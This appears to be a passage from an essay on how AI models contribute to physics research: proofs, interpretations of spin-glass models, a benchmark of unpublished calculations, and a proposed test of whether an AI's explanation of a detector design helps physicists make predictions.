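Several physicists have described a similar division of work. *Polynomial-time classical algorithms for mean-field models up to the glass transition* (2026) credits its core proof idea to 40 copies of GPT-6 Astra Pro that worked together for several days. The human authors then verified, rewrote and simplified the proofs. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Physicist Teams with AI to Solve a Decades-old Physics Maze*, the physicist Yin describes work on a chain of particles that can each point in several directions. The AI solved the case of three directions in a day. Yin then spotted a pattern in the two simplest cases and proved the result for any number of directions, so, as with MELVIN,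 a person generalised from an instance the machine had supplied.

The closest example to interpretation is *Physical interpretation of spin-glass models with correlated disorder* (2026). Spin glasses are disordered magnetic systems, and the single author wanted to know what certain correlated distributions mean physically. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 proposed explanations and worked out derivations in reply to the author's questions. The author checked every step, sent errors back for correction and decided which explanations to accept. Machines can evidently draft a physical interpretation, but the paper's AI-use statement doesn't include how many drafts were wrong, so readers can't tell from it how reliable the models are.

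### Hard calculations and old knowledge

Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* how the physicist Suvrat Raju wanted a test that models couldn't pass from memory. He and a colleague collected minor results that other physicists had worked out but never published. Each problem would take a leading specialist about a day. In preliminary results from September 2026, the best models solved about 60 per cent of the problems, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90 per cent.

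The test measures whether a model can carry out a long, well-defined calculation, and it plainly can. Interpreting a design involves many such calculations, so this ability removes one obstacle. But people already have the final answer for a design, because the simulator provides it. A test that marks only final answers can't show whether a model would pick out the one feature of a layout that matters.

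A model trained only on old texts would be another way to rule out memory. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis has proposed asking whether a model that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Inventing a theory is much harder than explaining a device that obeys a known one, so a smaller version of the test would suit designs better. One could train a model on texts from before 2016, give it MELVIN's ten-level setup and ask how the setup gets past nine levels. The model would have read about the 1991 experiment, but not about the general principle that the Vienna group drew from it.

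### Testing an explanation of a design

The most direct evidence so far is negative, since AI-Mandel's agents didn't notice that their gate resembled teleportation. But they ran on a small model from 2025, and their instructions were about proposing ideas, so the failure doesn't settle what a stronger model could do if asked for an explanation.

Research on chess suggests a way to test whether people understand an AI's ideas. Been Kim of Google DeepMind had grandmasters learn concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess program, by solving chess puzzles without verbal explanation. Newsroom America reports that the players got better at the puzzles and that their comments suggested some explicit grasp of the concepts, though it was hard to judge how complete that grasp was. According to the MIT Technology Review article, it is doubtful that the method would carry over to science, which has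 no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

Designed experiments may be an exception, because a simulator can check predictions about them. An agent could study one of the 56 detector designs that lack a detailed explanation and explain in writing how it works. One group of physicists would read the explanation and then predict, without calculating, how the sensitivity changes when someone removes a mirror, doubles a mass or blocks a path. A second group would predict the effects of the same changes from the layout alone. If the first group did clearly better, the agent's explanation would have given them what de Regt's criterion requires.
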